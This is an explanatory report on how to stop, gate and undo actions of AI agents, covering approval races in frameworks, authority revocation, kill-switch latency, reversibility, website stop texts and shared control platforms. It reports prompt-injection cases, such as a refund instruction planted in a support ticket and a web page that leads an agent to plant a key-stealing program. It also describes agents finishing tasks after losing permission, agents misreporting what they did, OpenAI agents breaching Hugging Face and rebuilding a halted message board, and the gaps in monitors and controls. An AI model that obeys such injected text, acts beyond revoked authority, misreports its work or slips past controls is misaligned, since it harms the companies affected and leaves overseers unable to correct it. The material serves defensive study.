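| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 0 of 300 |

Khan chose three tasks known to trigger the failure, so these figures don't estimate how often it happens in ordinary use. His test program also put the approval on one branch and the sensitive action on another, so the action would always go ahead when a model requested it together with a harmless lookup. The runs show that real models make such requests, and the differences between models reflect how often they make them.

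On customer-service tasks from an independent benchmark, models mostly looked things up in parallel and then made changes one at a time. None of the 71 batches that contained a sensitive action also contained a harmless lookup, although GPT-4o put two or more changes into 9 of its 52 batches. But when a task required two separate changes, such as deploying software and notifying people, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. It is an old model, and newer ones may behave differently.

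An attacker can also set up the combination. Khan planted a refund instruction in a support ticket. GPT-4o requested the refund alongside harmless lookups in 95 of 100 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. Each time a model did this, the refund went through while the framework was waiting for approval.

Khan found 13 public reports of related failures. None describes an action completing while someone was deciding whether to approve it, but such cases could go unreported because a person who rejects an action may never learn that a parallel one went ahead.

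### Repeated and late actions

LangGraph resumes a paused step by running it again from the beginning. If an agent pays an invoice and then, in the same step, asks for permission to archive it, granting permission makes the agent pay twice. LangGraph's documentation warns about this. The three other frameworks tested for this problem avoid it by saving the results of finished work.

Cancellation fails when a tool can't be interrupted. Frameworks often run an ordinary Python function on a separate thread, where it keeps running after the framework has reported the cancellation. Tools written in Python's asynchronous style, which lets the framework interrupt them while they wait, stopped cleanly in the three frameworks where Khan tried them, but the equivalent JavaScript tools did not. An operator pressing "cancel" can't tell which kind of tool is running.

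Timeout handling varied most among the frameworks. OpenAI's framework doesn't allow a timeout on a tool that it can't interrupt. CrewAI reports the timeout only after the tool has finished, so the user waits past the deadline and the action still takes effect. Some frameworks avoid failures that others have, so these failures are not inherent to building agents.

A tool can stop partway through a job if it checks for cancellation before each effect. *Nexus* (2026) tested this with a job set up to write twelve records, one every 200 ms, and cancelled after the third. Jobs that checked for cancellation stopped there, while jobs that didn't wrote all twelve records, including eight or nine after the cancellation response. This method depends on the tool's developer adding the checks, and it can't interrupt code between them.

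Khan also tested Temporal, which companies use to run long processes that must survive crashes. Temporal saves the result of each completed activity, so completed actions didn't repeat even when Khan forced a replay of the whole history. But a parallel action still went ahead while the process waited for approval, and activities still finished after a timeout. A cancelled activity stopped only if it regularly reported back to Temporal, because that is how an activity learns it has been cancelled. Temporal documents this cancellation behavior and doesn't suggest that waiting on one branch pauses the others, so Khan doesn't count these results as failures to do what Temporal promises. Moving an agent to Temporal would fix the double payment but not the email to the supplier.

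### A gate outside the framework

If a framework runs actions in parallel and an approval pauses only the branch that needs it, there are three ways to handle the other branches. The framework can make them wait, which loses the speed of running in parallel. It can let them continue during the pause. Or something outside the schedule can check each action just before it happens.

Khan's SoundGate takes the third approach. It is a small program, separate from the framework, that every side effect has to pass.

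1. Before acting, the tool sends SoundGate the name of the run, a fixed label for the action (such as "pay invoice 2026-0417") and whether the action needs approval.
2. SoundGate refuses if somebody has cancelled the run, if the action has already gone through or if a person has rejected it.
3. If the action needs approval, SoundGate holds it until the decision arrives. Otherwise it releases the action immediately.
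4. The tool acts only after a release.

A background thread that survives cancellation can still request a payment, but SoundGate rejects the request because the run is on its list of cancelled runs. When LangGraph repeats a step, SoundGate detects the repeated label and rejects the second payment. This works only if the tool uses the same label on every attempt.

SoundGate let no sensitive action through during the pause in any of the 1,200 live runs. It also blocked the failures Khan had found in all six frameworks. On 20 customer-service tasks, it released all 20 legitimate changes, adding a median of 1.1 ms to each.

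| Setting | Typical delay per action |
|---|---|
| Decisions kept in memory, one client on the same machine | About 0.05 ms |
| Decisions saved to disk before SoundGate answers | About 7–11 ms |

Saving the list of cancelled runs and completed payments to disk keeps a crash from erasing it. SoundGate handled up to about 12,000 actions a second when saving to disk.

All of this depends on complete mediation. If a developer forgets to connect one tool to SoundGate, that tool's actions bypass it. Khan tested Linux network rules that let a tool's process contact only SoundGate, so a forgotten tool produces an error instead of acting unnoticed. Those rules don't cover changes to shared files, which need separate restrictions.

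SoundGate also holds only the actions that somebody has marked as needing approval. If the company marked the renewal but not the email, the email would still go out. If SoundGate is unavailable, tools must not act, so payments stop until it is running again.

Khan checked the gate's logic with several formal methods, one of which covered about 75 million possible states of a model of the gate. They exposed two faults that ordinary testing had missed. The proofs apply to the model rather than the running program, but Khan compared the two over 12 million operations and found no difference.

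### Authority at the moment of effect

SoundGate records that somebody approved an action, but the approval may no longer be valid when the action happens. Suppose a manager approves an invoice at 09:58 and withdraws the approval at 10:01, and the payment goes through at 10:02. A check of the invoice, amount and account would still pass because none of them changed.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes checking authority in the same operation that makes the effect permanent. If the payment service checks just beforehand, the manager can still withdraw approval before the payment commits. The service can prevent this by locking the approval record while it checks the approval and commits the payment. If a different system keeps the approvals, that system can issue a single-use reservation for this exact payment, and the payment service uses up the reservation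 as it commits the payment.

The service also has to check that all its evidence comes from the same approval. Suppose the manager approves a payment to a supplier's account. The supplier then changes banks, and the manager approves a payment to the new account but later withdraws that second approval. The first approval is still live, and the second names the current account. A service that looks separately for "a live approval" and "an approval for the current account" finds both, even though no live approval covers a payment to the new account.

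Santos-Grueiro found 17 security advisories for such failures in three agent products. In 12, the approval did not cover the action that took place. In the other five, the approval survived a change that should have ended it, such as somebody rewriting the approved script. The makers have fixed all 17.

In one set of experiments, agents fixed software bugs but lost their permission to publish to the live system just before publishing the fixes. Without a permission check at the moment an action took effect, all 12 unauthorised publications went through. With the check, none did, and in 11 of the 12 cases the agent instead published to a test system it was still allowed to use. The check added less than 1 ms to operations that took about 50 ms. It protects only against changes that the policy covers, and only if every effect passes through the service that enforces the policy.

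### A model's willingness to stop

In the same study, when the models lost permission without notice, all five mostly completed the task anyway, even when they had a tool that would have revealed the change. A timely notice prevented nearly all unauthorised actions by the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, but fewer by Qwen and Gemma.

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) studies this willingness directly. An agent checks a server's health, and after its first or second command, a notice telling it to halt appears in the command's output. The test records whether the agent issues any more commands. One difficulty with this method is that models also learn to distrust instructions in tool output, and a genuine halt notice can look much like a prompt injection.

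AI safety researchers have long asked whether an agent might have an incentive to resist being switched off. Khan asks whether the controls work when somebody uses the switch. An agent that is willing to stop still can't recall a payment from another company's queue. If the platform's restrictions work, they block a payment even when the agent resists.

An agent's willingness to stop matters most where the platform's controls are incomplete. If the payment service refuses a request, an agent that accepts the refusal will stop there, while another may try to finish the task through the accounting software. In one of Khan's tests, Claude looked up the relevant records and then didn't take the sensitive action in 20 of 100 runs. Such caution is useful, but too infrequent for an operator to rely on.

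### Proving that an agent has stopped

When an agent has passed work to several services, fencing one of them isn't enough. Zhu and Wang describe how to establish that a withdrawn grant of authority can no longer cause anything new, a condition they call root-scoped quiescence. The "root" is the original source of the authority, such as the manager's permission to pay invoices.

1. A central record retires the manager's grant. From then on, nobody can issue or extend authority under it.
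2. Each service that can cause an effect installs a fence against the old grant.
3. Each service reports what it accepted before its fence took effect, and accounts for any unfinished work.
4. The services account for every message that was in transit between them.
5. A verifier combines the reports and returns one of three answers: stopped, not stopped or unknown.

The first step is to revoke the grant, but the queued payment is already authorized, so only the fence at the payment service can stop it.

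The fourth step is necessary because two services can both truthfully report that they have no work left while a message is travelling between them. Let S be the set of messages sent under the old grant, and E the set of messages with a recorded outcome, meaning that a service accepted them, a fence refused them or they expired. The verifier requires

S = E

and compares individual messages, because matching totals could hide a lost message and a duplicate. If a service accepted a message, the work that resulted also has to be accounted for.

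"Not stopped" means the verifier has found work that can still act, and "unknown" means evidence is missing or contradictory. Waiting longer never changes "unknown" to "stopped". If an outside supplier offers no way to check on a task or block it, and the task has no reliable expiry, its status may stay "unknown" indefinitely.

Shared workers make stopping an agent harder. If the finance director has also authorised the payment agent, shutting it down would stop her legitimate payments too. Leaving it running could let it finish the manager's payments under the director's authority, even though she never authorised them.

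Zhu and Wang deal with this by recording every combination of permissions that would be enough for a task. Let M be the manager's permission and D the director's. A task that needs either one has two possible supports, {M} and {D}, while a task that needs both has one, {M, D}. If the company withdraws M, the task that needs both has to stop. The task that needs either one can continue, but the payment agent can't simply relabel the payment; it needs a new authorisation under D for exactly the same remaining work.

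The test suite is small, with 17 cases run on local software and no outside services. A late action went through in both cases with only a cancellation, and in the one case that retired the authority but installed no fence. Adding the fence blocked the late action in both cases, and the fence survived a restart. All 17 outcomes matched Zhu and Wang's predictions.

These results confirm that the software follows the design, but not that a company could apply the design across real suppliers, which would be the difficult part. The formal proofs assume a complete list of every service and path the authority could use, and the OpenAI incident shows how easily an experienced operator can miss one.

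### Bad information in other agents

Withdrawing one grant may also be too narrow a response if other agents have already read the faulty agent's output. Zhan and colleagues tested this in a smart home where a planning agent produced a corrupted schedule and an assistant used it to control a lamp. A separate automation agent, which never read the schedule, controlled other devices. The table gives the average results when the alert came 15 seconds after the assistant started work.

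| Response | Wrong lamp commands after the alert | Commands from the healthy automation agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 10 |
| Reject the faulty schedule | 13 | 10 |
| Stop the faulty agent's team | 0 | 10 |
| Block all devices | 0 | 0 |
| Airlock | 0 | 10 |

Rejecting the schedule came too late because the assistant had already read it. Stopping the team protected the lamp, but the assistant could no longer answer any questions. Airlock records which agent has read what and traces the bad information to actions that haven't happened yet. It could withdraw only the assistant's permission to control the lamp, so the assistant kept answering questions, but most of those answers still relied on the corrupted schedule.

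To avoid a race between a stop and an action, Airlock rechecks each device command just before sending it, under the same lock that a stop command uses. A stop therefore either blocks the device command or comes after it has been sent. The design assumes that agents don't deliberately evade its recording.

### What can be undone

None of these ways of stopping an agent reverses a payment that has already gone through. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, calls rollback "the rarest capability" and finds that reversing outside effects is rarer still. Restoring the agent's own saved state is much easier, but that only makes the agent forget the payment, so it may pay again.

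Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring something exactly. Someone must have a full record of its earlier state. Whoever is responsible must be able to restore it without anyone else's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. The table applies these conditions to the invoice agent.

| Effect | How to undo it | What may remain |
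|---|---|---|
| A wrong entry in a draft report | Restore the saved version | Nothing, if no outsider has seen it |
| €1,840 sent to the wrong account | Ask the recipient or the bank to return it | The loss, if they can't or won't |
| A three-year subscription | Negotiate with the supplier | Some or all of the cost |
| Bank details emailed to a stranger | No way to undo it | The stranger's knowledge of them |

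Actions in the second and third rows need compensation, a new action that makes up for the first one. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of sending a cancellation message after a mistaken notification. It recommends that software show users which effects it can't reverse, because an "undo" button that reverses only some effects is misleading.

Restoring an old version can also erase later work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, added a later change by someone else, and then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. This removed both the agent's mistake and the later change. Merging the versions kept the later change when the two edits were in different paragraphs, but overlapping edits needed a separate decision.

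Even agreeing on what is reversible can be difficult. Waghmare and Sufi's draft register rates 536 tools on a five-level scale. Of the 203 that do more than read, it puts 115 in the hardest-to-reverse class. One of the researchers reviewed 150 of the ratings with an AI model's help and reached his own rating for 148, of which only 75 matched the register. Most of the rest were higher than the register's. His assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it often differed from those behind the register's ratings.

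Holding effects back until somebody has judged them avoids much of this. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor around the agent's virtual machine that holds effects back while the agent keeps working. It applies uncertain file changes to a copy that only the agent can see. It can also hold an outgoing request and give the agent a stand-in reply, if the agent doesn't need the real one. A request for information does need a real reply, so it has to be judged before it is sent.

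In one example, a web page causes an agent to add a small program to a code repository. The monitor can't determine whether the program is harmful, so it holds the change. When the program later runs and tries to send out a private key, the monitor blocks the transfer and discards the program. On AgentDojo, this approach reduced the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, compared with 82.7% without the monitor. Refusing every uncertain effect immediately was about as secure, but the agent completed only 42.7% of tasks. The monitor added about 1 to 2 ms to each operation, excluding the time needed to judge the effects it held.

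With a stand-in reply, the invoice agent could carry on as though a held payment had gone through. Any action based on that assumption, such as emailing the supplier to confirm the payment, would then have to be held too.

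## How fast a stop must act and what triggers it

Because a completed effect is so hard to undo, it matters how many more actions an agent takes between a fault and the stop. The number is roughly

N = r × (t₁ + t₂ + t₃) + w

where r is the agent's action rate, t₁ is the time to detect the fault, t₂ the time to decide on a stop, and t₃ the time for the stop to reach every system that could carry out an action. The last term, w, is work already in progress that will finish anyway. The table uses invented delays, an agent that takes two actions a second, and no work in progress.

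| Stop | Detection | Decision | Propagation | Further actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person responds | 60 s | 240 s | 60 s | 720 |
| An automatic rule responds | 1 s | 0.1 s | 0.5 s | About 3 |
| An automatic rule revokes a five-minute token that services check locally | 1 s | 0.1 s | Up to 300 s | Up to about 600 |

In the last row, the company detects the fault just as fast, but the payment service keeps accepting the token until it expires. If the revocation comes at a random point in the token's life, the average wait is 150 seconds, long enough for 300 actions. A faster detector would make almost no difference to that company until it shortens this wait.

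### Detecting the fault and deciding to stop

Detection can take far longer than a minute. OpenAI's agents first got onto the internet 55 days before the company traced the Hugging Face intrusion to them. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made that estimate in hindsight, after studying the incident closely.

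An automatic trigger is a rule that stops an agent without waiting for a person. The fastest triggers use facts an enforcement point already has, such as three refused payments in a minute, a request to an unapproved destination or a daily total above its limit. A model that reads the agent's output can catch subtler problems but takes longer.

Some monitors try to act before a violation happens. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, cites one that detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance. At two actions a second, that is less than two seconds' warning, which is barely enough for the automatic stop in the table and too short for a person to respond.

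If a person has to decide whether to stop an agent, someone must always be available. The intrusion at Hugging Face began on a Saturday. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a serious alert now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

OpenAI now also requires responders to pause the activity that set off a most-severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a sensible default, since an investigation can otherwise go on for hours while the agent keeps working. But an agent taking two actions a second could take 3,600 in those 30 minutes. OpenAI eventually wants severe problems to trigger a fully autonomous shutdown and lesser ones to trigger milder responses.

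### Getting the stop to the affected systems

A company can shorten the last delay, or reduce the damage an agent can do during all three.

| Measure | Effect in the example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limit payments to one every ten seconds | 36 payments in six minutes instead of 720 | Slows legitimate bulk work |
| Limit spending to €20,000 a day | Caps the loss however late the stop is | The agent can still lose the whole €20,000 |
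| Issue 30-second tokens | Up to 60 further actions instead of 600 | Needs ten times as many renewals |
| Push revocation signals to services | Cuts the wait to the time a message takes | A service that misses the message keeps accepting the token |
| Block the agent's network traffic | Stops new requests almost immediately | Doesn't recall requests a service has already accepted |

With pushed revocation, when the issuing service cancels a token, it immediately notifies every service that accepts its tokens. Each service then adds that token to a list of tokens it refuses. Short token lifetimes are still useful because they limit how long a cancelled token keeps working if a notification is lost.

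A gate such as Khan's SoundGate needs only about 10 ms for its check, while an agent taking two actions a second leaves 500 ms between them. Nearly all the remaining delay therefore comes from detecting a problem and deciding to stop the agent.

NVIDIA makes a similar promise about stopping an agent with hardware. In September 2026 it launched a platform that consists of OpenShell, a software sandbox that checks an agent's outgoing requests against a policy, and Sentry, an optional hardware monitor (Mascellino, 2026, *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents*). NVIDIA (2026) argued at the launch that agents need independent controls, partly because some agents in recent incidents had misreported what they did.

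Sentry runs on a separate processor that sits on the only path between the agent's machine and the model. It inspects the messages between them and examines the memory of the agent's sandbox from outside. An agent that takes over its own machine should therefore not be able to switch Sentry off. NVIDIA (2026) states that Sentry contains threats "in milliseconds".

The milliseconds figure is NVIDIA's own, and its meaning depends on when timing starts. *Nvidia says new tool can contain rogue AI agents in "milliseconds"* (Bomey, 2026) quotes the launch promise to quarantine agents "that attempt to move outside their boundaries". An agent that pays a fraudulent invoice through an approved service crosses no such boundary, so someone may still need hours to notice the payment. Cutting the path to the model prevents only new decisions. A script the agent has already started could keep sending requests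 unless the quarantine also blocks the script's network access.

### When one action is enough

The formula counts actions after the fault, but the first faulty action may do all the harm. If an agent starts making wrong payments of €25 each, the six-minute human response would allow 720 further payments, costing €18,000, while the automatic stop would limit the further loss to about €75. If the agent instead makes a single wrong payment of €18,000, neither stop would prevent the loss.

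Fast stops are useful against harm that builds up. An action that can do serious harm by itself needs a check beforehand, such as approval for a new bank account, a new contract or an email that sends customer records to an outsider.

A deliberate delay, such as holding payments until 17:00, can also leave time to fence the task. But it delays every legitimate payment too, which matters little for office supplies but a lot for an urgent repair.

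### False alarms and deliberate triggers

An agent taking two actions a second takes 57,600 in an eight-hour day. If an automatic trigger fires on one harmless action in 1,000, it will stop the agent about 58 times a day, and staff would soon relax the rule or turn it off. At one in 10,000, it would still stop the agent about six times a day. That may be tolerable if each false stop pauses a single invoice, but not if each one halts the whole accounts department.

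A stop can also do damage by interrupting work. Perez compares AI agents with older technologies that have the same problem. Shutting down a chemical plant abruptly can cause the release the operators want to prevent, so they have to stop its equipment in a safe order. On a railway, halting one train affects the others. If a stop interrupts the invoice agent after it pays an invoice but before it records the payment in the accounts, the invoice still looks unpaid and someone may pay it again. The harness should either record the payment or flag the invoice for a person to check.

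Attackers may try to trigger stops. Someone who knows that three suspicious invoices halt all payments could send three at the end of every month. Perez also describes an agent that obeyed a stranger who had changed his display name to match its owner's. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges.

The company has to verify who is ordering a stop, preferably with the same sign-in it requires for approving payments. A stop order should carry no other powers, so that an impostor can at worst interrupt the work. For automatic triggers, the best protection is a narrow response. One bad invoice should stop only the task processing it, and stopping anything else should require stronger evidence.

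### From one task to the whole fleet

The table gives one way the accounts department could divide its stops.

| What stops | When to use it | What the company loses | Who could order it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task | An invoice looks fraudulent | One payment is late | Anyone in the department, or an automatic rule |
| One tool | Someone has tampered with the vendor records | No agent can pay, but they can still read and match invoices | The accounts manager, or an automatic rule |
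| One agent | The agent keeps looking for ways around a refusal | All of that agent's work | The engineer on call, or an automatic rule |
| The whole fleet | A faulty model update affects every agent | All work by agents | A named security lead or deputy |

Stopping only some runs fails if the fault extends beyond them. For example, new OpenAI agents rebuilt the message board after the company halted the experiments that first used it. Someone must also be responsible for deciding when to restart, because the people under most pressure to resume work may not know whether the fault is gone. OpenAI now has clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

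A company may have to shut off more than it wants to. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, according to Perez. One of them, Claude Fable 5, did not return worldwide until July 1. Similarly, an operator whose agents all share one credential can't revoke it without stopping every agent.

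A stop switch also depends on someone using it. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Perez reports that people passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, although anyone was allowed to. He died ten days later. Since people can fail to press a labelled button beside a visible accident, a company shouldn't assume that an employee will shut down an expensive system because of an ambiguous alert.

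Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that Chris Krebs, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, suggests organisations should know whether they can spot an AI operating inside their network and whether they can shut it down fast. The best way to find out is to rehearse both.

1. Plant a harmless fault in a test copy of the agent, without warning the people on call. Do this at a weekend at least once.
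2. Record when the fault begins, when the alert arrives, when someone decides to stop the agent and when its last action goes through. These times give the three delays in the formula.
3. Look for anything that continued, such as queued payments, scripts or other agents working on the same task.
4. Restart the agent and check for missing or repeated payments.

A rehearsal also reveals simpler problems, such as a switch that requires a password only one employee knows.

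### Stopping somebody else's agent

A website can't end the process of a stranger's agent or revoke the agent's access to its model. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, tested whether a website could instead halt a malicious agent with text on its pages. Their benchmark, KILLBENCH, has 550 malicious prompts, covering harms such as collecting personal data and scanning for security flaws. The text appears on the second page the agent opens, and the main measure counts a halt only if the agent stops there, before any harmful action.

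They compared four kinds of text. One is a direct command to stop, written like a prompt injection. Another is a legal notice that cites computer misuse laws. The third is a string of characters optimised to make a small model refuse. The last, AutoGuard, comes from an algorithm that searches for wording to convince the agent its task is illegitimate.

AutoGuard halted 47% of runs on average and 98% in the best combination of agent and model, not counting runs in which the agent had already refused by itself. The direct command averaged 46%. When the agent's own instructions told it to ignore such text, the rates fell to 16% for AutoGuard and 8% for the command.

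The texts also stopped harmless agents. The table gives the results for GPT-5.2, the only model Lee and colleagues tested on legitimate tasks. The first column of results includes runs the model refused on its own, so its percentages can't reach 100.

| Text on the page | Malicious runs halted by the text | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | No result | 78.7% |
| Direct command | 52.9% | 0.8% |
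| AutoGuard | 50.0% | 22.0% |
| Legal notice | 31.9% | 1.6% |
| Optimised characters | 6.1% | 48.4% |

A website that used the direct command would turn away nearly every legitimate agent and still miss many malicious ones. It could block fewer legitimate agents by putting the text only on sensitive pages, such as payment or bulk-download pages. The halt rates are upper bounds, because the test ensures that the agent reads the text, while a real agent might never open the page.

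An operator's switch acts on the process, the credentials or the network, so it doesn't depend on the agent reading or obeying anything. The KILLBENCH texts, by contrast, rely on the same weakness as prompt injection, so models that become more resistant to injected instructions may also become more likely to ignore a stop.

A service under attack can stop an agent without the agent's cooperation. Hugging Face stopped OpenAI's agents by cutting off their access to its systems, without knowing whose agents they were.

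### Who may order a stop

Perez argues that, beyond building a working switch, somebody has to decide who may use it, what evidence justifies using it and whose knowledge counts when people disagree. His survey of forty AI laws, standards and company policies found binding stop requirements in only seven. Only three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, provide a way to stop a system in operation.

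Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that the person overseeing one can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring it to a halt in a safe state. The article sets no time limit for a stop, so a switch that takes six minutes might satisfy its wording. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to suspend it if there is reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

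Public authorities cannot use the stop button themselves, but they can order a provider to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules. A recall can include disabling the system. The deadline for complying can be as long as fifteen working days, which suits a defective product better than an agent making payments.

The EU's postponement of July 2026 covers these oversight duties as well as the logging duties, so neither set applies before December 2, 2027.

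In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, though whoever receives the order can refuse for good cause. Perez doubts that this would work in an emergency, because the power is spread across the whole government and no dedicated body supports it. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides the responsibility more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and state agencies can order a suspension. Perez found no AI-specific law in the United States that gives anyone the power to halt a running system. A bill called the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, had not passed when he wrote in October.

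He also analysed 1,213 incidents of harm from AI and found that nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80% of them. Where a stop had been possible but absent, deepfake and fraud cases mostly lacked the legal authority for one, while agent cases mostly lacked the technical means. The 80% is weak evidence of how often stops work, because two language models classified the incidents and a database of reported harm will tend to omit faults that somebody stopped in time. The result for agents still suggests that a legal power to order a stop would achieve little unless companies also had to build the switch.

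Stopping an agent doesn't settle who is liable for what it did. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that a company's technical controls can limit what an agent reaches without establishing who is legally responsible for its actions. It also argues that ordinary negligence law already gives directors a reason to insist on a way to revoke an agent's authority, because courts weigh the cost of a precaution against the seriousness of the harm. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on November 16, 2026, may test part of this argument. The state alleges that the company developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

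## Shared platform or separate builds

The company that runs the invoice agent may also have agents that answer customers, screen job applicants and fix software. Each team could build its own sandbox, credential service, action log and kill switch. Or one group could build all four as a shared platform, and the other teams would connect their agents to it.

The case for a shared platform is that teams need the same mechanisms, that these are hard to build correctly and depend on one another, and that agents from several teams sometimes have to be stopped or investigated together. This case rests on argument and engineering experience, not on a measured comparison between companies that share controls and companies that build them separately.

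### Testing the premises

Teams need similar mechanisms. In a companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Bengio and colleagues find that leading AI developers and cloud providers have independently built similar controls for managing agents. For example, Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud both offer identity services for agents.

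A platform tuned for one team could serve another badly, because two teams can need different things from the same mechanism. *AI platform engineering*, AI Engineer's reference page based on conference talks, describes how Abhishek Bhardwaj of OpenAI compared research and product sandboxes. A research team runs many trials in parallel and cares about how many finish in an hour, while a product team has a customer waiting for one result. The research sandbox has to stop code from tampering with the test that scores it, and the product sandbox has to keep customers' data separate.

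Plenty of evidence also shows that the controls are hard to build. Microsoft redesigned its agent after four failures, all six frameworks that Khan tested violated at least one of their guarantees about stopping, and a scan of six open-source projects produced 617 security findings. But frameworks are already shared software, and sharing a component spreads its faults as well as its fixes. Developers who relied on LangGraph to resume a paused step all risked paying an invoice twice. Anthropic's experience is more encouraging for sharing, since the widely used isolation software held up and the custom proxy failed.

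The controls depend on one another because some dangers come from a combination of permissions. Podala Narasimha describes a rule of thumb that Willison popularised and Meta formalised as the "Agents Rule of Two". Under this rule, serious harm usually requires one session to combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data or powerful actions, and a way to communicate with outsiders or change something. The invoice agent has all three. To detect this combination, software has to check which tools the session has, what its credential permits and which addresses its sandbox can reach. That is difficult if the information is spread across three unconnected systems that each use a different name for the session.

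However, this shows only that the controls within one deployment should work together. A team that built all four well could achieve that without a shared platform. The controls' dependence on one another supports a shared platform mainly because it makes each separate build harder.

The need to stop agents across teams is a more direct reason to share a platform. If a model update is faulty, a responder may have to stop agents in every department. One person working through forty different procedures, at five minutes each, would need 200 minutes. A fleet-wide stop requires a list of agents, a common way to identify them and a stop signal that works on all of them, but not a common sandbox. OpenAI recommends an inventory that records each agent's owner, its purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. A company with three unconnected agents could manage with that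 inventory and three tested switches.

### Forty deployments with four controls each

Suppose the company has forty deployments, each with four controls. Separate teams would need 160 builds. A shared platform needs four builds and forty integrations, each of which connects one deployment to all four controls. If every build has a 5% chance of a defect and every integration works, the average number of defective controls across the deployments is

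separate: 160 × 0.05 = 8

shared: 4 × 0.05 × 40 = 8

The averages are equal, but the likely outcomes are very different.

| Result | Separate builds | Shared builds |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of defective controls | 8 | 8 |
| Chance of no defects at all | 0.03% | 81.5% |
| Chance of at least 40 defective controls | Practically zero | 18.5% |

Sharing by itself replaces a near-certainty of a few scattered faults with an almost one-in-five chance of a fault in every deployment. If the harm from each defective control simply adds up, neither approach is better. But forty failures together may do more than five times the harm of eight, because an attacker needs to find the flaw only once and responders must deal with every deployment at the same time. If harm grows with the square of the number of defective controls, sharing makes the expected harm about five times as large. The defect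 rate of the shared builds would have to fall from 5% to about 1.1% to offset that increase.

Such a fall is possible because each shared build can receive far more work. Suppose a separate build takes one week, so all 160 take 160 weeks. If each of the forty integrations also takes a week, the platform team has 120 weeks left for its four builds, or 30 weeks each. Thirty times the effort might not remove four-fifths of the defects, but it would allow much better testing.

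Integrations can also fail. If each has a 5% chance of breaking one control, the shared approach averages about ten defective controls instead of eight. The platform team would have to cut the defect rate of its builds to about 3.75% to match the average for separate builds.

The calculation assumes that separate builds fail independently, which biases it against sharing. Forty teams may well use the same Linux kernel, framework and model, and a serious flaw in any of these could affect all forty even without a shared platform. Four AI developers each ran their own tests, but their agents reached real systems from test environments run by the same outside supplier.

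### How quickly a repair reaches the agents

Sharing can also reduce harm by shortening how long a defect stays in use. Suppose a company's permission to send data to a model provider ends on Friday. AI Engineer explains that the effect of changing the rule depends on how the platform supplies the check.

| Form of the shared check | Where a fix takes effect |
|---|---|
| A project template that each team copies | Only in future copies |
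| A library inside each agent's software | In each deployment, once its team installs the new version |
| A service that requests pass through | In every deployment that uses the service, once the operator changes it |

Only the service can reliably meet the Friday deadline, and only if every request to the provider passes through it. An old agent with a direct connection would keep sending data.

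As a hypothetical example, if separate teams take 30 days on average to repair a defect and the operator of a shared service takes two, the eight defective controls add up to 240 days of exposure with separate builds and 16 with the shared service. A shared service may take longer to repair, however, if its operator has to test the fix against forty kinds of work. A defect that nobody notices stays in use under either approach.

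### Outages, attackers and workarounds

If all agents depend on one platform, its failure can stop them all. The usual answer is to run the checks near each agent and send settings to those checks from a central service. NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes checks that keep using the last working settings if they can't get new ones, so an outage in the central service doesn't stop work already under way.

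An agent that keeps running on old settings during an outage may not receive a revocation issued in that time. AI Engineer distinguishes routing from permission. Old routing information may still get a request to the right place, but it doesn't establish that the caller still has permission to send data there. The invoice agent could therefore keep reading invoices under old settings during an outage, but its payments should wait.

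Attackers also have more reason to target a platform that holds the credentials and rules for forty deployments. OpenAI's package server shows how useful a shared service can be to them, since it gave agents in many sandboxes a place to exchange notes and a route to the internet. Separate credentials for each team limit what an attacker gains from breaking into one team's area, but they don't help much if the attacker controls the central service and can change everyone's rules. A company can reduce this risk by keeping the central service small and requiring two people to approve changes to its most important rules, but it can't remove the risk without giving up central control.

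The platform team may also be slow. If adding one website to an allowlist takes three weeks, someone will run the agent on a laptop with a personal password instead. OpenAI warns that controls that make legitimate work difficult can push people towards less governed tools. In the example, if only two of the forty teams bypass the platform and use no controls, eight controls are missing, as many as the average number of defective ones.

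OpenAI's remedy is to show operators which limit blocked a task and what evidence would justify an exception. The company can also configure its payment service to accept agent requests only with credentials from the platform. A team that bypasses the platform then can't make payments through agent requests, though an employee could still let an agent use a personal login to the payment website.

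### Common mechanisms with local rules

A shared platform's rules will be too general if the platform team writes all of them. Noyan's fixed ban on combining uploaded files with web access would have blocked 31% of one department's tasks. The obvious compromise is for the platform to supply the mechanisms and each team to write the rules for its own work.

| Control | What the platform supplies | What the accounts team decides |
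|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Isolation software and a network proxy | Which folders and addresses the invoice agent can reach |
| Task-scoped credential | Token exchange | That each payment token covers one approved invoice |
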